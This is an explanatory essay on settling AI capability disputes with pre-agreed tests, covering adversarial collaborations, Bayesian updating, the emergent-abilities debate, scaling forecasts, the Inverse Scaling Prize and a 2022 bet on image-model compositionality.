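# Settling disputes about AI capabilities with tests both sides accept

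## How a dispute about AI capabilities becomes a test

Disputes about AI capabilities concern what AI systems can do, or will be able to do by some date. Capability here means what a system can do under stated conditions, which may differ a good deal from what it tends to do in ordinary use. People in these disputes often draw opposite conclusions from the same result. Some have tried to avoid this by agreeing on a test before anyone sees the result. They have placed bets, published benchmarks (fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule), run randomized trials and organised forecasting exercises. Much of the method comes from psychology, where its record is mixed.

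Suppose a sceptic claims that language models, the systems behind chatbots, will never plan. A defender produces a three-week itinerary for Japan that a model wrote, with trains, hotels and a budget that adds up. The sceptic answers that the training text contains thousands of itineraries and the model has blended a few. The defender brings up an agent (a model that acts through software tools) that worked on a program for several hours. The sceptic credits the engineers who built the tools. When another model's itinerary includes a museum visit on a day the museum is closed, the sceptic counts this as proof and the defender blames the prompt.

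This dispute can go on for years even if both people are honest. They have no shared definition of "plan", and they haven't said which model they mean, what tools it can use or how many attempts it gets. Because the sceptic says "never", there is no date by which the sceptic could be proved right. The biggest problem is that neither person has named a result that would make them concede anything. Scientists get stuck in the same way. *Generative Adversarial Collaborations* (Blohm, Peters and colleagues, 2024) describes 15 teams of opponents whom a neuroscience conference brought together to work out what they disagreed about. Many of the teams found that both camps could interpret the same evidence as support for opposing theories, and that they disagreed partly because they defined words such as "generalization" and "representation" differently.

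The two people can resolve the dispute through operationalization, which means replacing the vague claim with an observable result that counts for or against it. They then agree in writing on anything they might otherwise argue about later. The planning dispute could be handled as follows.

1. Name the observable result. The two settle on delivery schedules. A program generates 100 fresh problems, each with a depot, some vans, customers who accept parcels only at certain hours, and a road closure that the model learns of after the vans have left. Another program checks whether the revised schedule breaks any constraint. Fresh problems deal with the complaint about copied itineraries. The schedules remain a proxy, a measurable result that stands in for the thing people disagree about, and a sceptic who thinks them a bad proxy should object now.

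2. Fix the system and its elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, budget and training that bring out what a model can do. Which version of the model? Who writes the prompt? May the model run code? The last question matters here, because a sceptic may refuse to call it planning if an ordinary optimisation package does the work. The harness, the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions during a test, needs the same treatment, as later disputes over the ARC-AGI benchmark show.

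3. Set a threshold and a date: 80 valid schedules out of 100, by 30 June 2027. Without the threshold, a score of 55 would let both people claim victory. In a bet or a forecasting question, the written rules that decide the outcome are the resolution criteria.

4. Record each side's probability of a pass. Say the defender writes 55% and the sceptic 10%. Had both written 50%, the test would probably not touch their disagreement, and they would do better to look for another.

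5. Write down what each outcome would imply. The sceptic might accept that a pass would show real planning, or might say that it would show only skill at delivery puzzles. It is better to hear the latter before anyone has paid for the test.

6. Choose a judge. A third person whom both trust keeps the predictions, runs the test and rules on cases that the document did not foresee.

The fifth step is the easiest to skip. Two people who skip it can agree on every detail of the measurement and still argue about what the result means for their original dispute.

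### Where the method comes from

In psychology, an adversarial collaboration is a study that people with opposing expectations design together. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics, did the most to promote the method. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports an adversarial collaboration on one of his own best-known findings.

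Kahneman and Amos Tversky had told people about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Most thought it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. That cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman argued that people judge by resemblance to a type. The error also appeared when one group estimated how many women like Linda were "bank tellers" and another estimated how many were "bank tellers and active feminists". Ralph Hertwig suspected the wording. In "we invited friends and colleagues", the word "and" takes in everyone who belongs to either group, and some participants might have read the question that way. He proposed the wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement" and predicted that the error would disappear. Kahneman accepted the wording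 and predicted that the error would remain. Barbara Mellers, the neutral arbiter, collected the data.

The two sides agreed on one joint experiment, after which each could propose one more. Each participant judged only one of the three descriptions. In some versions, participants also judged unrelated "filler" categories, such as high school teachers. The figures are average estimates of how many out of 100 women like Linda fit each description. The error occurs when a combined description gets a clearly higher average than "bank tellers" alone.

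| Experiment | "bank tellers" | with "and" | with "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint design, one filler category | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Hertwig's proposal, no filler | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Kahneman's proposal, five fillers, ranking first | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

Kahneman's prediction held in the joint experiment and in his own follow-up, while Hertwig's held in the experiment he had proposed. Nobody had expected the filler categories to matter this much. Kahneman considered the ambiguity explanation conclusively rejected and offered a new explanation for the odd result, which he admitted he had devised after the fact. Hertwig agreed that ambiguity mattered less than he had thought, but still thought it explained the experiment without fillers well. They still disagreed at the end, as they acknowledged in the paper. Twenty years later, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency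 estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the comparison with 1,032 people. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. The error appeared for Linda, with no support for the ambiguity explanation, but not for a companion story about a man named James.

Mellers and colleagues afterwards drew up a protocol. Participants should look for results that would change their minds "at least to some extent", and should state in advance how they would interpret results they dislike. The arbiter writes these statements down, because people misremember what they predicted. Everyone should accept beforehand that the initial study will be inconclusive. The arbiter controls the data and may publish with one side if the other withdraws.

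They also believed that they had invented the method. Four months later, they apologised in an *Erratum* (2001) to Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke, who had used much the same method in 1988 in a dispute about goal-setting. In *Theoretical adversarial collaboration*, McQueen and Müller (2026) treat the 1988 study as apparently the first explicit case. McQueen and Müller also distinguish the method from ordinary tests of rival theories, such as Arthur Eddington's eclipse observations of 1919, because in an adversarial collaboration the disputants try to define outcomes that would lower their own confidence.

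In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations whether beliefs had shifted. About 34% said they had, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave answers the researchers classed as complicated. No scholar thought the results fitted the opponent's view better than their own, and five complained that the opponent had not moved far enough. The researchers knew of no adversarial collaboration in which one side had openly admitted thorough defeat. The figures also leave out collaborations that collapsed, because all the scholars who answered had finished or nearly finished their projects. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues reported a more encouraging case in June 2026, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. People tend to overestimate the share of minority faces in a display,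 and the two camps disagreed over whether they do so even more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority in the viewers' own community. Language models sorted the competing claims and drafted experiments, which the researchers refined. After seeing the data, the two camps converged in their confidence in the key hypotheses.

Most of these projects now also use preregistration, a separate tool in which researchers publish their predictions and analysis plan before they collect the data. The same data can be analysed in different ways, and Isch and colleagues point to studies in which teams analysed the same data and reached divergent conclusions. A published plan keeps researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing which one helps their case. It doesn't ensure that the test is fair to the other side, since a team can preregister an experiment that its opponents would have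 called irrelevant.

The rationalist community (a loose network of people who write about reasoning and, often, about AI) has an exercise called double crux that can help two people choose what to test. The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian nonprofit, taught it in its workshops. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view of the larger dispute. Each person looks for their own cruxes until the two find one that they share but answer differently. Suppose the defender expects companies to hand their logistics over to models within five years, and the sceptic doesn't, believing that models cannot repair a plan once something goes wrong. They have a double crux if the defender would drop the forecast on learning that models cannot do this, and the sceptic would accept it on learning that they can. The road closure is then worth including in the delivery test. Often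 two people find no double crux, because each holds their view for several reasons and losing one changes little. Forecasting researchers use a less strict standard, a question's value of information, which is how far its answer would move someone.

### A contest between two theories of consciousness

The most elaborate adversarial collaboration so far concerns how the brain produces conscious experience. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's capacity to influence itself, and its proponents locate that network mainly at the back of the cortex. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely in a burst of activity called ignition, with the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, playing a central part. Proponents of both theories joined a neutral group, the Cogitate Consortium, to design the tests.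 Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the protocol in 2023 as *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, two years before the results came out in *Nature*.

Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds while scanners or electrodes recorded their brain activity. Neutral teams collected and analysed the data, tuning their analyses on a third of the sample and keeping the rest for the final test. The preregistration defined a pass and a failure on three questions: which brain areas hold the content of an experience, how activity develops while the experience lasts, and which areas synchronise.

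The results challenged both theories. The workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it vanished, but none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both bursts. Integrated information theory predicted sustained synchrony between areas at the back of the cortex for as long as the image lasted, but the main analysis found only brief synchrony, at lower frequencies than the theory required. Other results supported each theory. Activity at the back of the cortex tracked how long an image stayed on the screen, and the prefrontal cortex carried information about whether participants were looking at a face or an object.

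Both camps interpreted these results largely as expected. In the paper's supplement, the proponents of integrated information theory wrote that the findings corroborated their overall claim and suggested that sparse electrodes had quite possibly caused the missing synchrony. On the workspace side, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace* counts several of the analyses as validating key predictions of the theory, including the burst after an image appears. The consortium declined to give a verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

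Part of the trouble was that the tests covered claims about brain regions, which, as Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge, a theorist could revise while keeping the mathematical or computational core of the theory. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* similarly calls all three predictions quite peripheral. In the terms of the delivery test, the two camps had done the measurement steps about as well as anyone has, and had even agreed on interpretations, but they had not tied the core of either theory to a result. The contest continues with *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), which sets out tests of the same two theories in monkeys and mice.

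### How far a pass or a fail should move anyone

The defence about sparse electrodes is a claim about probability. It amounts to saying that the experiment might well have missed the synchrony even if the theory were true. The likelihood ratio makes such claims explicit: it is how much more probable a result is under one view than under the other. To update a belief, express it as odds and multiply:

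odds after the result = odds before × (probability of the result if the model has the ability ÷ probability of the result if it lacks the ability)

Suppose an onlooker starts out 50% confident that the model can plan, which is odds of 1 to 1. A model with the ability would pass the delivery test only 60% of the time, since the prompt may be poor or the time limit too tight. A model without it would pass 5% of the time, through luck or a fault in the checking program. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.60 ÷ 0.05 = 12, which raises the odds to 12 to 1, or a belief of about 92%. A fail has a likelihood ratio of 0.40 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.42, which lowers the belief only to about 30%.

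So the same test gives strong evidence when the model passes and rather weak evidence when it fails, because a capable model has only a 60% chance of passing. It may fail for many reasons unrelated to planning, such as running out of its allotted text halfway through an answer or writing a correct schedule in a format that the checking program rejects. Better elicitation prevents some of these failures. In the table, the starting belief stays at 50% and the chance of an undeserved pass stays at 5%, while the chance that a capable model passes varies.

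| Chance that a capable model passes | Belief after a pass | Belief after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (weak elicitation) | 80% | 46% |
| 60% | 92% | 30% |
| 90% (strong elicitation) | 95% | 10% |

When elicitation is weak, an onlooker learns almost nothing from a failed test. This is why "we tried it and it didn't work" carries little weight in arguments about AI unless the speaker can say how hard they tried.

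The asymmetry holds only if undeserved passes are rare. If the test problems had leaked into the training data, so that a model without the ability would pass 40% of the time, a pass would raise the belief only to 60%. The asymmetry also depends on the claim. A haulage firm that wants to know whether a product works the way its dispatchers will use it should test it with their prompts. If the product fails, the firm has its answer, even if an expert could have got the same model to succeed.

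Suppose the defender starts out thinking there is a 90% chance that the model can plan, and the sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance. If both accept the figures of 60% and 5%, a pass raises their estimates to about 99% and 57%, and a fail lowers them to about 79% and 4%. They still disagree, but a pass cuts the gap roughly in half. People who start far apart can therefore still learn from a test, provided they agree on how likely each result is under each view.

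Often they don't, and the recorded forecasts help to expose this. A sceptic with these beliefs should expect a pass about 10% of the time, the figure in the fourth step above. Suppose the model passes, and the sceptic now says that a system with no ability to plan would have passed half the time anyway. On that assumption, the pass should raise the sceptic's confidence that the model can plan only from 10% to 12%. But someone who believed this beforehand should have forecast a pass at about 51%. The objection may still be right, but the written forecast of 10% shows that it is new.

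Defenders can explain away any failure by blaming the elicitation. One check on this comes from the consciousness study. Ferrante and colleagues argue that weak instruments are unlikely to explain the missing prefrontal burst, because the same region responded strongly when the images appeared, and electrodes elsewhere in the brain picked up responses when they vanished. A test of an AI system can similarly include easy delivery problems that both sides are sure the model can solve. If the model fails those as well, the harness is probably broken. The two sides can also let the defender do the eliciting, within a budget they agree on beforehand, and allow one more round after a failure, as Kahneman and Hertwig allowed each other one more experiment.

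## Do new abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

The delivery test would settle what one particular model can do, but many disputes about AI concern models that nobody has trained yet. In those disputes, people have to plot the scores of small, medium and large models and extend the curve to estimate the next model's score. In 2022 a group of researchers, most of them at Google, argued that this doesn't work for some abilities.

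In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They concluded that nobody could predict such an ability by extending the trend from smaller models. They measured size mainly by training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), and also by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it).

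One curve from Wei and colleagues uses arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. A model gets two worked examples and must then add or subtract three-digit numbers or multiply two-digit ones. Scores for GPT-3, a family of OpenAI models from 2020, stay close to zero while training compute grows by several orders of magnitude, then rise sharply at 13 billion parameters. Scores for LaMDA, a Google family, stay near zero until 68 billion. The researchers found similar jumps when models unscrambled words, answered questions in Persian or took MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

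If they were right, the failure of today's largest model at a task is poor evidence that the next one will fail too. Their example was Word in Context, a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the problem and suggested trying a different design. Google later scored well above chance with PaLM, which had the same general design as GPT-3, by scaling it up to 540 billion parameters. This mattered to people worried about AI safety because a dangerous ability might also appear without smaller models showing any sign of it.

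The size at which an ability appears varies between models, though. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues thought better training data or differences in architecture might explain this.

### How a metric can produce a jump

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo at Stanford argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the models had been improving steadily and that the scoring had hidden it.

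A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose that a correct answer has L tokens and that the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Under exact match, the answer earns a point only if every token is right. The chance of that is p multiplied by itself L times, or p^L. A gentler metric counts the wrong tokens, and their expected number is L × (1 − p). For an answer of 10 tokens the two metrics give:

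| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of an exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3 | 3% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

A model that improves from 50% to 80% accuracy per token has eliminated more than half its errors, but its exact-match score rises to only 11%. Improving from 80% to 99% then adds almost 80 points. On a graph of exact-match scores, the ability seems to appear suddenly after a long period of almost no progress.

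Model size comes in through the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. For a single token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct one. Researchers have found that the average loss falls smoothly as models grow, roughly as a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore wrote the loss of a model with N parameters as (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative. Then:

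p = e^(−loss), so the chance of an exact match = p^L = e^(−L × loss)

An exact-match score is exp(−L × loss), where L is the answer's length in tokens and the loss is per token. The score therefore stays near zero until the loss approaches 1/L, and it reaches 37% when the loss equals 1/L. A one-token answer reaches that score at a loss of 1, but a ten-token answer needs a loss of 0.1, so the same family of models seems to learn the longer task much later.

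Small test sets make the effect worse. A model that gets each token right 50% of the time will get a ten-token answer exactly right about once in 1,000 attempts. On a 100-question test, it will score zero about nine times out of ten, and when it does, it will look the same on a graph as a model that has learned nothing.

Wei and colleagues had already seen part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss was improving even in small models whose scores had not improved. They also warned that exact match could hide steady progress on long answers. They thought this was at best an incomplete explanation of the jumps, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests, which don't require long answers.

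Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice grading has a threshold too, because the model earns the point only if it gives the correct option the highest probability. With two options, a model scores 0 if it puts 49% on the right one and 1 if it puts 51% on it. The Brier score instead uses the squared distance between 1 and the probability on the right option, so it also improves when that probability rises from 30% to 49%.

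### Rescoring the same answers

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation's predictions in three ways. First, they had four GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Exact-match scoring produced the usual jump on the longer answers. When the researchers scored the same outputs by how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct each answer, performance improved smoothly as the models grew. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. As the target answers got longer, accuracy fell roughly geometrically, as p^L implies.

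The other models in the dispute were private, so the researchers reanalysed published BIG-Bench results for them. Human annotators had found emergent abilities under only 4 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. Two of these, exact match and multiple-choice grading, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. This is weaker evidence if most BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics, because most jumps would then appear under them whatever the cause. The researchers ran a more direct test on LaMDA, whose outputs were available. When they took tasks on which LaMDA had jumped under multiple-choice grading and rescored them with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared.

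BIG-Bench also gives researchers many chances to find a jump by accident. Its tasks (at least 220), metrics (about 40) and model families (about 10) can be combined in tens of thousands of ways.

For the third test they tried to manufacture emergence in image models, where as far as they knew nobody had reported it. They trained small networks of different sizes to recognise handwritten digits, and accuracy rose gradually with size. When they gave credit only if a network classified every image in a set correctly, scores jumped sharply. They got the same result with networks that compress and rebuild photographs. As these networks grew, the average error fell smoothly, but the number of photographs rebuilt to within a chosen error rose sharply.

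The image experiments prove that a metric can create a jump, which the algebra had already largely established. The rescored GPT-3 answers are better evidence that a metric created one of the famous jumps in language models, because only the scoring changed.

How much follows from this depends on the version of the claim. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in the paper that some previously claimed abilities appeared to be mirages, and that they were not claiming language models cannot have emergent abilities. Schaeffer put it more strongly in an article by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, saying the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

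### A smooth curve is not yet a forecast

The two sides had confused whether performance improves smoothly under some metric with whether someone who had only the small models could have forecast when the useful ability would arrive. A sudden change can be predictable, as when water freezes at a known temperature. And a model might get steadily closer to correct sums for years while its developers have no idea when an accountant could rely on it.

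The accountant also has good reason to prefer exact match, because one wrong digit makes an invoice total wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that the best metric depends on what people want, and that human judgments of usefulness might have thresholds.

A smooth metric helps forecasters only if they can translate it into the score that matters. The formula p^L does this, but it assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged is false. Suppose a model gets 90% of tokens right in ten-token answers. If errors are independent, 35% of its answers are perfect. If every answer contains exactly one mistake, none are perfect. If all the mistakes fall in one answer out of ten, 90% are perfect. So a forecaster who knew the next model's per-token accuracy exactly could still be very wrong about its usefulness.

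Later evidence suggests that the choice of metric explains many of the jumps in ability, but not all. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, still saw a jump on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, another multiple-choice test, when they used a continuous metric based on probabilities. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a similar finding that, on certain tasks, an ability appears once a model's loss falls below a particular value, whether or not the metric is continuous. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time in small models. This is evidence of a real reorganisation, although a change in vocabulary is not yet a useful ability.

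Anyone claiming that an ability appeared suddenly now has to rule out other explanations besides the choice of metric. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, proposes checking whether the jump remains when the metric, the prompt or the subset of questions changes, and whether some mechanism inside the model changes as well. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions can show a threshold that neither group shows on its own, and some apparent abilities come partly from the examples that the researcher supplies in the prompt.

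None of these checks produces a forecast. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, still describes emergent abilities as hard to predict by simply extrapolating from smaller models. In 2024, two groups tried to predict them with more elaborate methods.

### Forecasts that later models could refute

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) preregistered their forecasts in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. In May 2024 they published formulas for predicting the scores of future models and promised to report back after four months. By 1 September, other developers had released 20 models on which to test the formulas, including Llama 3.1 405B, then one of the most capable open models.

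They had started with 77 existing models from 21 families. Earlier forecasters usually worked within a single family, which left them with three to five points on a curve. This may explain some of the apparent suddenness, since a steep but smooth curve looks like a step when it has only five points across a huge range of sizes. Pooling the families gave a much more detailed curve but created a new problem, because some families get far more ability from the same training compute than others.

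Ruan and colleagues therefore stopped using compute as the measure of scale. They took each model's scores on standard benchmarks of abilities such as knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming, and reduced them to three numbers that captured about 97% of the variation between models. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict a model's score on each target task from those three numbers. To imitate a real forecast, they fitted the curves on weaker models and tested them on stronger ones. Their main targets were four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent: subtraction, multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian.

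The preregistered forecasts for these tasks did well on the new models and beat forecasts based on training compute. On a set of school mathematics problems, the researchers called their forecasts for models prompted without worked reasoning "a bit off", though these still followed the general trend. The researchers graded their own predictions, but they had published the formulas, so anyone could repeat the exercise.

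The paper's formula for three-digit subtraction shows how the method works. Using scores from the paper, it predicts about 80% correct for Llama-2 7B, a model from Meta, and less than 1% for OPT-66B, an older and much larger Meta model. The two took similar amounts of compute to train, so a forecast based only on compute would have been similar for both. Oddly, the formula gives the most weight to a multilingual language test and the second most to a programming test. It relies on the tendency of model abilities to rise together and contains no theory of how a model learns to subtract.

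The main limitation is that the forecaster needs the new model's scores on the other benchmarks, so somebody must have trained the model already or must forecast those scores separately. In July 2024 the researchers revised the paper to make this clearer. Within a model family, the three numbers rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, so in principle one can predict a benchmark score from a training budget, and then predict performance on the task from that score. When the researchers tried predicting directly from compute within one family, they were accurate on one task and wrong on another, both for the Qwen1.5 models and for OPT. The preregistered test therefore counts against the idea that these abilities are unrelated to everything else a model can do, but it doesn't show that someone could have predicted years ahead when they would appear.

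### Finetuning small models to see what is coming

Snell and colleagues tried the harder task of forecasting an ability while every available model was still at or near chance. They used finetuning, which is additional training on examples of one task. A finetuned model begins to beat chance at a smaller size than a model that only sees a few examples in its prompt, and more finetuning data lowers that size further. The researchers varied the amount of data, measured how the size changed, and extrapolated to the size at which a model would begin to beat chance without finetuning.

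They described each curve with a simple formula:

score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

The score stays at its floor, B, until the model's loss falls to E, the point of emergence, and then climbs in a straight line with slope A. The researchers found that with D finetuning examples, E was close to k × (log D)^α + C, where k, α and C are constants estimated from the data. To forecast how an ordinary prompted model would perform, they set D to the small number of examples in the prompt.

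The test used OpenLLaMA, an open-source family with models of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Snell and colleagues fitted their formula using only snapshots of the smallest model, taken at intervals during its training, and checked the forecast against the two larger ones. On all four benchmarks, they predicted the point of emergence to within 0.1 units of loss. When they withheld the more advanced snapshots, they could still forecast MMLU 4.3 times ahead in training compute and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 3.9 times ahead. For CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, they managed only 1.9 and 2.3 times.

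They chose benchmarks on which the larger models were already known to succeed, so unlike Ruan and colleagues, they did not publicly commit to a forecast before the answer existed. The results were also slightly inconsistent. On GSM8K, one forecast failed narrowly between two that succeeded, and three of the supposedly incapable snapshots had technically just passed the point of emergence, though they scored under 3%.

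Snell and colleagues made one real forecast. On APPS, a difficult programming benchmark, the models in Meta's LLaMA 2 family all scored under 0.2%. The researchers predicted that the ability would probably appear at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). They could not check this because the largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion. The forecast also helps show how demanding their criterion was. Going from 70 to 325 billion parameters corresponded to a drop in loss of only about 0.15, so an error of 0.1 in loss could mean a large error in model size. Most of their errors were below 0.1.

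A fourfold lead in compute helps a developer choose between two sets of training data, one of the applications Snell and colleagues tried, but it gives a government very little time. They compared it with the 1,000-fold lead that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4, on an ability that smaller models already showed in part.

Their work also makes it less clear what "absent" means in the original definition. The small models failed when prompted but succeeded after finetuning on a few hundred or a few thousand examples. Snell and colleagues didn't know whether finetuning had brought out something the models could already do or had sped up learning that would otherwise have needed a larger model. Two sides disputing whether an ability is present should therefore say whether finetuning counts as a fair way to elicit it.

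### A prize for tasks on which larger models do worse

All of this assumes that larger models are no worse than smaller ones. In 2022, a contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize invited the public to find exceptions. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the rules and results. The organisers suspected that training a model to predict human text would make it worse at some tasks. They offered up to ten third prizes of $5,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and a grand prize of $100,000.

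Entrants submitted at least 300 test questions, an argument that the task mattered, and a plot showing that larger GPT-3 models did worse on it. The organisers then ran the questions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, which entrants could not have used to select their examples. They also had contractors check the answers. Without that check, an entrant could win by swapping the labels "true" and "false" in an ordinary quiz, since a better model would then score lower.

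The contest attracted 99 submissions over two rounds. Eleven won third prizes, and none qualified for a higher one. On most of the winning tasks, larger models did worse in most of the model families tested, even though people found the tasks easy. McKenzie and colleagues sorted the tasks by the probable cause of the decline. When told to repeat a sentence exactly, larger models were more likely to correct a typing error in it, apparently because they had learned the usual wording more firmly. They also copied faulty human reasoning. On other tasks they seemed to answer an easier question than the one asked, for instance by overlooking a "not".

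The fourth cause was misleading examples. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses one of these tasks, hindsight neglect, to explain inverse scaling. The model must say whether a bet was worth taking given the odds. In all the examples in the prompt, good bets win and bad bets lose. In the final question, someone takes a bet with a 95% chance of losing $50 and a 5% chance of winning $10, and happens to win. The bet was still a bad one, but a model that has picked up the pattern in the examples will judge the bet by its outcome.

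Within a few months, a sceptic could no longer cite several of the eleven winners as problems that scale would not solve. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of the eleven tasks, performance fell at first and then recovered in sufficiently large models. When the researchers put a single worked example in the prompt, the trend on every task that had shown a decline became either U-shaped or flat. McKenzie and colleagues included these reversals in their own account. They also reported that performance improved with size and then got worse on a task where models had to ignore an instruction hidden in the input. They concluded that even the direction of a trend in small models may not hold in large ones.

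The contest's rules were fixed well enough to establish that larger models did worse on these tasks at the sizes tested, but not that even larger models would also do worse. A bet on that would have needed to specify the model size.

Researchers have kept finding cases where larger models, or models given more computation, do worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks on which models become less accurate as they spend more computation on reasoning before they answer. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 questions from standard benchmarks on which larger models do worse, across the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. On these questions, Llama models with 2 to 13 billion parameters scored between 48% and 68%, and those with 70 to 405 billion scored between 41% and 54%. The paper selected the questions because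 larger models did badly on them, which partly explains the size of the gap. The selection does not as easily explain the agreement between families. According to the paper's title, limiting the length of answers reverses the ranking. If so, the larger models may have had the ability all along and failed to show it because their answers were too long.

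## The 2022 bet on whether image models would learn to combine objects correctly

In 2022, a blogger and one of his readers bet on whether three years of ordinary progress would be enough for image models to learn to combine objects correctly. The best-known image generator at the time couldn't do this at all.

The task was compositionality, which in a picture means that each object has the attributes given in the description and is in the right relation to the others. DALL-E 2, which OpenAI had just released, was bad at this. Given a request for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right, it drew most of the shapes and colours but combined them incorrectly.

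Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a critic of relying on ever larger neural networks, had been collecting failures like this for years. In 2020 he listed simple questions that defeated GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and suggested investing in different approaches. In 2022 he complained that image models asked for a horse riding an astronaut would put the astronaut on the horse. A reader commenting on Marcus (2022) gave the partial explanation that DALL-E had learned to match captions with images. A model can usually do that well while ignoring word order, which is the only difference between "a horse riding an astronaut" and "an astronaut riding a horse".

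Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answered Marcus in a 2022 post, "My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs". According to a summary by Surge AI, a company that provides human evaluations of AI systems, he argued that bigger models of the same basic kind, given more data and computing power, would stop making most of the errors. Alexander expected the image failures to disappear after a few months of research. A commenter called Vitor thought the failures showed that the systems had no internal model of the world. "Truly solving this issue seems AI-complete to me", he wrote, meaning as hard as building human-level AI. He offered to bet and asked for ideas on how to make the claim testable.

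### The terms

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, a post from July 2025, Alexander proposed five pictures:

1. Stained glass: a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth.
2. Oil painting: a man in a factory, looking at a cat in a top hat.
3. Digital art: a child riding through a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail.
4. 3D render: an astronaut in space, holding a fox that is wearing lipstick.
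5. Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral, holding a red basketball.

On 1 June 2025, Alexander or Vitor would give these prompts to the best image model of the day, which Alexander would choose. The model would produce ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five prompts, at least one image had the scene "correct in every particular". The loser would pay $100, although Surge AI gives the stake as $3,000. Alexander would announce the result on his blog, and Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would settle any disagreement.

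That's an undemanding pass mark. If a model draws a scene correctly in a fraction q of its images, the chance that at least one image in ten is correct is 1 − (1 − q)^10. Assuming that the five prompts are equally hard and that the images are independent:

| Share of images that are correct | Chance of passing one prompt | Chance of passing at least three of five |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 5% |
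| 7% | 52% | 53% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% |

Alexander would have had slightly better than even odds of winning the bet even with a model that got the scene wrong 93% of the time. As one of the blog's readers later pointed out, this meant Vitor was making a very strong prediction. The terms included no probabilities and did not specify what a win for either side would show.

### A victory claimed after three months

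In September 2022, Alexander announced in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that he had won. Researchers and beta testers had helped him get his prompts run on several newer models. Stable Diffusion passed none. Google's Parti passed two and got a third scene right in the eleventh image, one past the limit of ten. Imagen, another Google model, passed three by his count: the cat, the llama and the basketball. Google had announced Imagen in May, so Alexander thought the ability had probably existed before Vitor bet against it.

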